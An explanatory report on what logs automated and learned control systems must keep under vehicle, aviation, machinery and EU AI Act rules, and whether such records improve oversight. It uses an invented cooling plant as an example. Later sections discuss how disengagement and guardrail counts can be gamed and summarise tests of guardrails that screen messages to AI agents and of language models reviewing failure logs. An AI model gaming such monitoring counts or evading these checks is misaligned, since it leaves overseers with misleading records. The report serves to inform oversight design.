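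The log also records the ODD only indirectly. The cause of a transition demand can be a "planned event", such as the end of the motorway, or an "unplanned event", such as roadworks or bad weather. An investigator who finds "unplanned event" at 08:44:17 knows that the car issued a transition demand but not whether it had detected traffic cones or snow. If the car failed to detect the roadworks, it would issue no demand and the log would have no entry.

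### The new UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules take two forms because countries belong to different treaties. One is a UN regulation that supports mutual recognition of approvals. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. A global technical regulation binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into its own law.

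The UN regulation, proposed as No. 185, was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The treaty's depositary received the draft on 28 July (United Nations, 2026). Countries then have six months from notification to object, so the regulation cannot enter into force before late January 2027. This fits the forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 by CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

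The new framework covers more of the information an investigator needs than Regulation 157 does. An April 2026 guidance document for the recorder, summarised by the rule-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists exits from the ODD and fallback responses among the time-stamped events. It also calls for time-series data, including vehicle motion and sensor information, around triggers such as collisions.

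Regulators argued over the details until late in the process. In February, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK submitted a proposal on "detected objects" (GlobalAutoRegs, *DSSAD*, 2026). Objects detected by the software are intermediate outputs, unlike raw images, which are inputs. In April, the recorder group agreed to require images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The forum's experts amended the recording specifications again before the final vote.

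A window of that length would have covered every label change in the Tempe timeline, which began 5.6 seconds before impact, but it might not cover what happens after a crash. Cruise's first video from San Francisco was also 14 seconds long and did not show the dragging.

The framework puts more weight on a manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Manufacturers can explain their design choices in the safety case, but not in Regulation 157's event log. Because the manufacturer writes the safety case, an authority has to check whether the explanation is complete.

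### Vehicle rules in China, the United States and Germany

China's mandatory national standard GB 44497-2024 has applied since 1 January 2026 to recorders for automated driving in passenger and goods vehicles. Recorders must store time-stamped events, along with longer segments of data around events such as collisions, including data about the surroundings. The standard also covers storage, data security and crash resistance. These records can give more context than a list of who was in control, although data about the surroundings does not necessarily show how the software chose its path.

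The United States has separate rules for crash reporting and event recorders. A standing order from the road safety regulator NHTSA, first issued in 2021 and amended in June 2025, requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or advanced driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The report form has a field for whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD). This is useful, but the company fills it in after the crash and can ask NHTSA to keep the answer confidential. The order doesn't require continuous storage of ODD parameters or intermediate outputs.

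The US rule on event data recorders, Part 563, sets the format and minimum contents of the data if a manufacturer installs a recorder, but doesn't require one. The minimum contents include speed, accelerator position and whether the driver was braking in the seconds before a crash. The original rule required 5 seconds of this data at two readings a second. A December 2024 amendment lengthens this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, with compliance originally due from September 2027. This would increase the data for each measurement about twentyfold, but the data still wouldn't show what the driving software had detected, or even whether the software was in control.

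The EU requires event data recorders in new cars. Under its rules, published on EUR-Lex, if a sensor has failed and cannot supply a required value, the recorder must store the failure. Other logs could do the same, so that a reader can tell a broken sensor from a missing entry. Negotiators are still revising the parallel UN rules, and in June 2026 governments and industry disagreed about recording frequency.

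California's Vehicle Code comes closer to meeting a crash investigator's needs. It requires autonomous vehicles to have a separate mechanism that captures sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. An engineer who also had the exact software might be able to regenerate the intermediate outputs from that data.

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires anyone who keeps a driverless vehicle to store data that includes its position, software status, speed, commands from outside, and environmental and weather conditions. The duty covers near misses and other conflict situations as well as accidents. An investigator could use the weather data to check whether the vehicle was within the weather limits of its operational design domain (ODD), though the law does not require a record of whether the vehicle was inside the ODD at each decision.

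### Logs under the EU AI Act

Unlike the vehicle rules, which list events for one technology, the EU AI Act sets general duties for high-risk systems in many sectors. The same law can therefore cover a water pump and a medical device, but developers have to work out which events matter.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the deployer monitor the system in use. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

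The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. For a control system, it sets no sampling rate and does not require ODD results or intermediate outputs. It seems reasonable to read events "relevant for" identifying risks as including guardrail interventions, but it is less certain that forecasts or rejected plans count.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

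The phrase "under their control" could leave a record divided between two companies. Suppose the invented plant buys its policy from a supplier that runs it in the cloud, while the guardrail runs on site. The supplier has the forecasts and scores, and the operator has the guardrail decisions and temperature readings. Each can meet its own duty even if their clocks differ by a minute and the operator's log omits the supplier's version names. The articles do not require a shared release number or clock reference, so the contract needs to require both.

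An operator that builds the system for its own use is both provider and deployer, and has the duties of both, including the documentation described below.

### The duty to document the objective

Annex IV lists the technical documentation that a provider must prepare before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service. The provider must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its parameters. It must also document the main design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, and the trade-offs it made to meet the Act's technical requirements.

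For the invented plant, this would include the goal of saving electricity, the penalty above 26 °C and the assumption that load changes by less than 1 MW in five minutes. A careful provider would give the cost formula and the value of λ, but a provider that wrote only that the system "balances energy savings against inlet temperature" might still claim to meet the duty.

Annex IV also requires a description of relevant changes over the system's life. A change that affects compliance and that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment may be a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. If the plant's provider originally assessed weights from 10 to 50, cutting the weight from 50 to 10 is a planned change. If it assessed only a weight of 50, the operator should not treat the cut as a routine settings change.

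The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Authorities can ask for it, but the Act does not require the provider to give every deployer a copy. The deployer receives instructions for use, which must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. An operator that buys a controller should therefore use the contract to request the objective and its weights.

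### Which control systems are high-risk

A control system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an independent body must assess under the EU laws listed in Annex I.

A learning-based control system can also be high-risk under the EU AI Act because of how it is used. Annex III includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

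The invented plant shows that this test can be hard to apply. Large data centres can be critical digital infrastructure, and the Act's recitals give fire alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component. A controller that saves electricity has a different purpose. If a separate conventional guardrail would keep the hall cool when the controller fails, the operator has a good argument that the controller is not a safety component. The argument is weaker if the guardrail uses the controller's learned forecasts to determine what is safe, because a fault in the forecasts could then disable the protection. The operator should record its answer and reasons, and review them when the design changes.

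Cars and aircraft belong to a separate part of Annex I, so Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not apply to them directly. The EU must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new rules under its vehicle and aviation laws. This is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section contains Article 12, but the six-month storage duties are in the next section. Aviation rules could therefore adopt Article 12's logging aim and set a different retention period.

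A learned system that manages traffic lights can fall directly under Annex III of the EU AI Act, while one that drives a car falls under vehicle law, even if both affect the same junction.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. That regulation resulted from the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed amending both the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation law.

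| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (THEMIS 5.0, 2026) notes that other new AI Act rules began to apply on 2 December 2026. Those rules did not make the logging duties for high-risk systems apply any earlier.

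Systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so an old plant could run for years without an Article 12 log. Its operator would still have a practical reason to add one before replacing the controller, because records of the old controller provide the baseline for judging the new one.

### Learned safety functions in machinery

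The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets a more specific duty for robots and other machines than the AI Act does. If a machine's control system has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decision-making of its software-based safety systems. That data must be kept for one year after collection. A separate log of interventions and uploaded safety software versions must be kept for five years after each upload.

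This requirement refers to the decision-making process, so recording only the final commands may not be enough. For a robot arm that stops near people, the relevant data could include the detected person, the estimated distance and the rule that triggered the stop. But the requirement covers only safety systems, so a network that chooses the fastest way to pack a box might fall outside it if a separate safety system stops the arm.

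The regulation also limits the data's purpose to demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It doesn't give an injured worker or an outside researcher a general right to read the log. The AI Act originally applied directly to machinery, but negotiators reopened that question during the 2026 amendments. A robot manufacturer should check the current versions of both laws.

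### Standards for AI logs

Technical standards can turn a general duty into specific requirements that engineers can implement and test. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that monitoring plans should define the telemetry, thresholds for investigation and triggers for corrective action. It also notes that people often discover incidents and near misses only after analysing the logs.

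ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on AI system logging, concerns common logging capabilities and an information model that would let different systems describe events consistently. Its draft European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The AI Act sets out the broad classes of events that such a standard has to support. The examples below show what these events might look like in the invented plant.

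| Purpose under Article 12 | Possible events in the invented plant |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Entry into the guardrail zone; a violation; no acceptable action |
| Identifying substantial modifications | A new model, objective or guardrail setting |
| The provider's monitoring after sale | Forecast errors; drift alerts; intervention rates |
| The deployer's monitoring in use | An ODD exit; a switch of controller; a human override |

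One event can belong to several classes. A manual switch to the old controller may alert the operator to a problem and later help the provider find a pattern. The software should store the event once and label it with both purposes, because duplicate entries would inflate the count.

ISO/IEC 24970 circulated as a draft international standard in 2025, and prEN 18229-1 is also a draft, as the prefix "pr" indicates. An operator that follows either draft should record its date, since later versions may change the fields. Using a final standard would normally be voluntary. If the Commission lists a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following an ISO standard alone does not create this presumption.

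Carmakers already have a narrower standard. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) defines a minimum set of data elements and a common record format for events that meet its trigger threshold. It warns that an automated driving system could be the only source of information about a collision. The document is a recommended practice from an engineering society, so companies must follow it only if a law or contract requires them to.

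### How long records must last

Some retention rules set a minimum, while others force deletion.

| Record | Period |
|---|---|
| Automatic logs under the AI Act | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Technical documentation under the AI Act | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Safety decisions under the Machinery Regulation | One year |
| Safety software versions under the Machinery Regulation | Five years after upload |
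| Sensor data from a collision in California | Three years |
| Handovers between driver and system in Germany | Deletion after six months, or after three years if there was an accident |
| Flight recordings after an accident in the EU | 60 days, unless investigators direct otherwise |

The German rule limits how long records are kept, to prevent a permanent record of drivers' journeys, while the AI Act sets a minimum period so that investigators can still get the records they need. A company that uses the same six-month setting in every product may therefore delete some records too soon and others too late.

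For the invented plant, six months of logs would cover about 52,000 decisions but not a full year of weather. An engineer who suspects in July that a heat exchanger is getting dirty would want to compare the readings with last July's, but if the operator deleted logs after six months, the earliest would be from January. The ten-year design file would still contain the old value of λ, but nobody could check how the plant had behaved with it. The operator has good reason to keep the plant's logs longer than the minimum, though it may need to remove staff names earlier.

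### Gaps between the rules

The table shows what the main rules require for each of the four kinds of information. "Not specified" means the rule's recording or reporting provisions do not mention that information, although an operator may record it voluntarily.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Objective and rationale | Operating conditions | Intermediate outputs | Guardrail events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
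| EASA Issue 02, EXP-05 to EXP-09: guidance | Not specified | ODD monitoring results | Depends on the system boundary | Deviations from expected behaviour |
| UN Regulation 157: in force | Not specified | Only a broad cause for takeover requests | Not specified | Emergency and minimum risk manoeuvres |
| New UN regulation on automated driving: adopted, not yet in force | Safety case | ODD exits, according to the recorder guidance | Sensor information around triggers; detected objects under discussion in early 2026 | Fallback responses, according to the recorder guidance |
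| China's GB 44497-2024: mandatory | Not specified | Surroundings during selected events | Some system data during selected events | Selected safety events |
| US crash-reporting order: binds named companies | Not specified | Whether the vehicle was in its ODD | Not specified | Crashes only |
| US Part 563: applies if a recorder is installed | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Crashes only |
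| EU AI Act: high-risk duties postponed | Required by Annex IV | No runtime fields specified | Not specified | Events relevant to identifying risks |
| EU Machinery Regulation: applies from 20 January 2027 | Not specified | Not specified | Data on safety-related decisions | Safety decisions and software interventions |

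## Do such records improve oversight?

Laws that require logs are based on the assumption that logs make systems safer. There is good evidence that logs help investigators explain accidents, but weaker evidence that they help organisations prevent further ones. Logs could also help someone step in before anything goes wrong, but badly presented data can make things worse.

### Explaining accidents

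The crash of Air France Flight 447 comes close to an experiment, because investigators studied it first without the flight recorders and then with them. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. For almost two years, the main evidence about its last minutes was 24 maintenance messages the aircraft had sent automatically. Investigators could tell from these that its airspeed readings had become inconsistent, but not how the crew had responded. The flight recorders, retrieved in May 2011, showed that after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recovered from the stall.

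The messages were enough to justify replacing some of the speed sensors, and the recordings gave airlines a reason to change how pilots train for high-altitude stalls. The intermediate outputs from the Tempe crash let engineers separate several faults that all looked like a failure to brake.

These are individual cases, and famous investigations tend to be those whose records survived. But records contribute directly to explanations, so a few well-documented cases are fairly convincing. The benefit depends on investigators getting the record, as the disputes over Cruise's and Tesla's data show.

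### Flight data monitoring

Airlines also use data from flights on which nothing went wrong. After each flight, software compares the recording with set limits, such as a maximum rate of descent near the ground. An analyst discards false detections and looks for patterns, such as steep approaches to one particular runway. The airline then changes its training or procedures and checks whether the pattern becomes less common. *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, based its case that these programmes improve safety on the early experience of US airlines and the testimony of foreign ones. At the time, GAO counted about 33 foreign airlines and four US airlines with such programmes.

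The aviation journalist David Learmount reports in Flight International that Scandia Insurance compared US airlines, which had mostly not adopted flight data monitoring, with airlines elsewhere that had. Airlines that had monitored flight data for more than 14 years had less than half the accident rate of the US carriers. Those that had done so for seven to 14 years also had a lower rate.

This is weak evidence that monitoring caused the difference. The airlines chose whether to monitor, and those that started early may have been more careful in other ways. They also flew different routes and aircraft, and Learmount's account mentions no adjustment for this. Aircraft type alone can make a larger difference than the insurer found. According to Airbus' *Hull Losses*, the newest generation of airliners had 0.10 hull losses (aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair) per million flights in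 2025, less than a third of the previous generation's rate.

Comparisons over time have similar problems. The helicopter magazine Vertical reports that the fatality rate of US commercial air travel fell by 83 percent in the first decade of a joint safety programme that began in 1998. The programme used data to choose its measures, but it introduced many of them together, so nobody can attribute the fall to flight data alone.

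Accidents are now too rare for one airline to measure the effect of monitoring directly. At 0.10 hull losses per million flights, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would expect one every 20 years. Even if monitoring halved that rate, the airline could not confirm it within a working lifetime. It has to count events that precede accidents instead, and assume that fewer of these events means fewer accidents.

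The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) examined those earlier steps in a two-year trial that gathered 11,500 hours of flight data from helicopter operations. CAA's *Final Report on the Helicopter Operations Monitoring Programme (HOMP) Trial* (2002) covers individual events and routine measurements. According to Learmount, the monitoring identified significant safety issues, and the operator acted to correct them. Several of the most serious issues resembled the causes of earlier North Sea accidents and incidents. The manager responsible spent about an hour a day on the work, while the fleet added an average of about 16 flight hours of data each day.

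The trial therefore supports two parts of the argument for prevention: that a reviewer can find hazards in ordinary data and that an operator will act on them. It had no comparison group and did not show that accidents fell.

US airlines had held back from collecting the data because they feared that others would use it as evidence against them. In 2001 the US aviation regulator adopted a rule that limits its own use of such data to punish airlines and pilots. An operator who wants cooling plant staff to report honestly why they overrode the controller faces the same confidentiality problem on a smaller scale.

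### Alarm overload

An operator on shift has only minutes to use data. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and a valve then stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid backed up through the process until a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons.

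The operators had plenty of data. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), they faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion. HSE's investigation found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. The control system had 2,040 alarms and displayed 87 percent of them as high priority, so the priority labels did little to help operators find the important ones. No screen showed an overview of the whole process.

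People also learn to ignore alarms after long exposure to unnecessary ones. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso gas plant in Australia, where operators normally received at least 300 or 400 alarms a day. In one incident they received 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. An explosion at the plant killed two workers in 1998.

*Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of alarm guidance that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published in 1999. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines EEMUA's targets with those of two international standards. It defines an alarm flood as starting when an operator gets more than about ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five.

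| Measure for one operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, stable plant | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a long period, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80 / 15 / 5% | |

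The IChemE Safety Centre designed these figures for large process plants with a central control room and advises smaller sites to adjust them. It also warns that operators need alarms most during an upset, which is when most alarm systems fail.

Two experiments tested the targets on a pipeline simulator. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing article by two people involved in the research, describes both. In the first experiment, students received one, two, five, ten or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Their response time was the same at up to ten alarms but rose significantly at 20. Grouping alarms by priority on the screen reduced the delay. The journal paper on this experiment, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

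In the second experiment, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at each of several higher alarm rates. They spent about 19 seconds on each alarm when 15 arrived every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 did. At that highest rate a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so a queue formed. The professionals kept up with the urgent alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones. They were about twice as fast as the students at 20 alarms per ten minutes, but the two groups performed about equally at ten.

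Attending to the 275 alarms at Milford Haven, at 19 to 26 seconds each, would have taken one person between one and a half and two hours, but the two operators had a combined 22 minutes.

The experiments measured how fast operators handled alarms when they had almost no other work to do, so Chemical Processing treats the results as an upper limit. An operator who is also answering a phone and starting a backup pump can handle fewer alarms. This is one reason for the lower target of about one alarm per ten minutes, which also gives the operator time to assess a problem, act, and see the process respond. None of this research measured whether meeting the targets reduces accidents.

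Suppose the invented plant sounded an alarm for each of Thursday's 90 guardrail interventions. The daily average would be 0.6 alarms per ten minutes, which is within the target. But the interventions came in three long runs, during which the operator on shift would have heard an alarm every five minutes. HSE says every alarm should have a defined response. An intervention that kept the air cool needs no response, so it belongs in the log. An alarm makes sense when the guardrail finds no acceptable setting, or when the air is still warming despite the guardrail's action.

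Timing also determines whether the alarm is useful. If the air is at 26.5 °C and rising by 0.3 °C every five minutes, it will reach 27 °C in about eight minutes. An alarm at 26.5 °C is therefore too late for someone who needs ten minutes to respond. An alarm at 26.2 °C would leave about 13 minutes.

Even a well-designed alarm does not guarantee the right response. HSE's *Control systems* says designers typically assume that an operator will fail to act correctly one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in 100. If the invented plant needed a correct takeover 20 times a year, the usual assumption would mean two failures. This is a strong reason not to make an alert operator the only protection for a hard limit.

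### California's disengagement reports

A record can also become less useful when outsiders treat it as a score. For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars with a person behind the wheel to report every disengagement. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the driver to take over immediately. The DMV published the reports each year, and journalists ranked companies by how far their cars drove per disengagement.

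The second part of the definition depends on judgement. In its first report, Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, listed 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles. It left out many more occasions when its test drivers took over, because it considered them routine. In 69 of the 341 cases, the driver had taken over for safety. Google simulated what the car would have done in those 69 cases and concluded that it would have hit something in 13. Depending on which takeovers it counted, Google could have reported thousands of events, 341, 69 or 13 from the same driving.

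Apple's 2018 report shows how much the counting rule matters. Its cars disengaged roughly once a mile under the rule it used until July. After Apple began to count only "important" disengagements, the rate fell to about one every 2,000 miles, too large a drop to come from improvements to the cars in a few weeks.

Small numbers of disengagements also made companies hard to compare. For 2019, Baidu reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200. Baidu ranked higher, but with only six events, its true average could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. The ranking also did not adjust for the roads each company used, although a car on an empty suburban street meets fewer difficult situations per mile than one in central San Francisco.

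The ranking gave companies reasons to test on easy roads and to classify borderline cases as routine. It also gave them a reason to discourage takeovers, and a test driver who hesitates to take over may cause a crash. It is hard to prove that any company acted on these incentives. Google wrote that minimising disengagements was not its objective, and in 2020 Waymo publicly rejected the measure as a guide to its system's abilities.

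Driverless cars made the disengagement count even less informative, because they have no test driver to take over. In April 2025, the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with more specific ones on events such as system failures and vehicles that get stuck. Waymo now publishes its crashes per million miles next to estimates for human drivers. A company has less freedom to redefine a crash than a disengagement, but serious crashes are so rare that it takes many miles to detect a difference from human drivers.

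### Could guardrail counts suffer the same fate?

Operators could game such records, especially if a regulator or customer ranked plants by guardrail interventions. The operator of the invented plant could cut the count by loosening the guardrail, handing hot afternoons to the old controller, or merging several episodes into one. None of these changes would make the plant safer, and loosening the guardrail would make it less safe.

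*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber checks the messages that enter and leave its customer-facing AI agents. Each agent has a stated purpose, and the team tested whether the guardrail blocked messages outside it. Companies can choose whether to block harmless but irrelevant requests, such as asking a travel assistant for a poem. Of the 2,180 messages in the test, 996 were supposed to be blocked, 496 of them only because they were out of scope. A company that allowed those 496 would have had 500 messages to block, with the same model and users.

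Pal and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining two error rates.

- The false-approved rate is the number of messages wrongly approved, divided by all the messages that the guardrail should have blocked.
- The false-blocked rate is the number of legitimate messages wrongly blocked, divided by all legitimate messages.

The operator of a cooling plant can likewise measure how often a guardrail errs. Suppose engineers review 1,000 of the policy's proposals and judge 40 of them unsafe. If the guardrail changed 38 of those 40 and 48 of the 960 safe ones, it missed 5 percent of the unsafe proposals and needlessly changed 5 percent of the safe ones. The total number of interventions, 86, is not enough to calculate these rates, because it would be the same if the guardrail had changed only 10 unsafe proposals and 76 safe ones.

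These rates need a fixed definition of "unsafe" that does not depend on the guardrail's settings. For the plant, it could be any proposal that would have raised the air temperature above 27 °C in a simulator the developers do not control. The operator would still have to publish the number of decisions and the conditions, for the same reasons as for near-miss rates.

As further protection, the operator could report a measured quantity, such as how many hours the air spent in each half-degree band below 27 °C, using readings from a separate thermometer. Renaming an event would not change these figures, although a badly placed thermometer could still make them misleading. The operator should also keep counts for finding faults separate from counts for comparing companies. Engineers learn more if they log every doubtful case, but they will be reluctant to do so if each one lowers the company's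 ranking.

### People and software reviewing logs

Software might read logs that no one has time to read in full, but tests of language models in 2025 showed that the task was difficult. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 335 failures from three business software systems, with more than 68 GB of logs and measurements. The best combination of model and tools identified the cause in about 11 percent of cases. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. The best methods identified the agent responsible in 53.5 percent of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2 percent.

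Current models are much more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to what a good tool could find today. The two tests also could not measure a false-alarm rate, because every log in them came from a failure. An operator needs that rate, since almost all of a plant's log records normal operation.

Pal and colleagues report false alarms, but their software judges single messages as they arrive and does not review past logs. With only a general description of the agent, the software caught 57.3 percent of out-of-scope messages and wrongly approved 25.0 percent of all messages it should have blocked. After the team gave it a list of permitted purposes and revised the list once, it caught 93.5 percent and wrongly approved 4.7 percent. It wrongly blocked about 3.7 percent of legitimate messages in both cases. The team revised the list after studying errors in the benchmark, which could have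 inflated the gain, but it also ran a check on held-out data.

The improvement came from telling the reviewer what the system was for. The design record could provide the same information to software that reviews a plant's log. If the record states that the designers accepted short periods above 26 °C, the software can skip those and report the long ones.

Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work when few messages need blocking. In the benchmark, nearly half of the messages needed blocking. If only 100 out of 10,000 did, a guardrail with the same error rates would catch about 95 of them and also block about 366 of the 9,900 legitimate messages, so roughly four in five blocks would be mistakes. A person who spent two minutes reviewing each block would need more than 15 hours. In a separate test on typical user queries, the model approved 99 to 100 percent of legitimate ones. Even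 if it wrongly blocked only 1 percent of the legitimate messages in this example, about half of the blocks would be mistakes.

None of these studies measured how long people took to check the software's findings, or whether they started to trust the software too much. A fair trial would give some reviewers the software and others only the log, mix a few known faults into weeks of normal operation, and count the faults found, the false alarms and the hours spent.

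### Why a number needs context

A rise in the invented plant's intervention rate from 1 to 31 percent is as ambiguous as a drift alert. The cause could be a heatwave, a new customer's computing load or a badly recalibrated inlet sensor.

Leest and colleagues use "context" to mean any information beyond the model's inputs, its predictions and the true outcomes. Their review sorts it partly by what it describes:

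- the current state of the surroundings or equipment, such as the weather or a pump that is out of service
- the relationships between parts, such as which sensors feed which forecast
- rules and expectations, such as the permitted range of a reading or the usual load in August

In the example, the weather record would support the heatwave explanation, and the maintenance log would support the sensor explanation. To tell whether a faulty sensor could have caused the interventions, the reviewer also needs to know which calculations use its readings.

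Organisations often have this information but keep it where a reviewer will not find it. Leest and colleagues describe engineers who set monitoring rules by personal judgement, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10 percent. They record their reasons only in chat threads or private notes, so when an engineer leaves, the alert remains but nobody knows why the threshold is 10 percent. Poorly set thresholds produce too many alerts, much as they did in control rooms.

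Averages can also hide a problem in one set of conditions. If the plant's forecasts are wrong by 1 °C during the hottest 3 percent of decisions and by 0.1 °C otherwise, the average error is only 0.13 °C. A reviewer who sees only the average would think the forecasts were good, even though they are least accurate when the guardrail most depends on them.

### Is logging only paperwork?

A sceptic could argue that a company can log every event and pass every audit without changing anything. The log may make matters worse if managers cite it as proof that someone is in control. The evidence supports this objection. Operators in Australia routinely ignored alarms. In Tempe, managers in Uber's group could have reviewed recordings of its test drivers, but the NTSB found that they rarely did.

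Gaube and colleagues describe a similar danger in human oversight, where an organisation creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm but not the means to prevent it. An operator is in that position if she must approve every setting within five seconds and needs a manager's permission to switch away from AI control. After an accident, the log would show her approval, and she could be blamed for a decision she had no real chance to change.

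A record is only one part of oversight. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. Those people need time, resources, enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. The helicopter trial met most of these conditions. One manager had the job, it took about an hour a day, and the operator changed its practices in response to the findings.

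At the invented plant, an engineer might be required to review each episode of guardrail interventions by the end of the next working day. At ten minutes an episode, Thursday's three would take half an hour, whereas reviewing all 90 interventions separately would take 15 hours. She would also need authority to return the plant to the old controller without asking the manager whose bonus depends on the electricity saved. To discourage neglect of the log, the software could switch to the old controller automatically if nobody completed the review in time.

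Such an arrangement can become a formality, because an engineer can sign off a review without reading anything. An auditor could test this by inserting a few marked practice faults into the review queue and checking how many the engineer reports. Gaube and colleagues' definition offers a better measure, which is whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, an operator should be able to show changes prompted by the log, such as a corrected sensor or a larger safety allowance, and later data on whether each change worked. If a year of records has led to no such change, either the plant ran exceptionally well or nobody was using the records.
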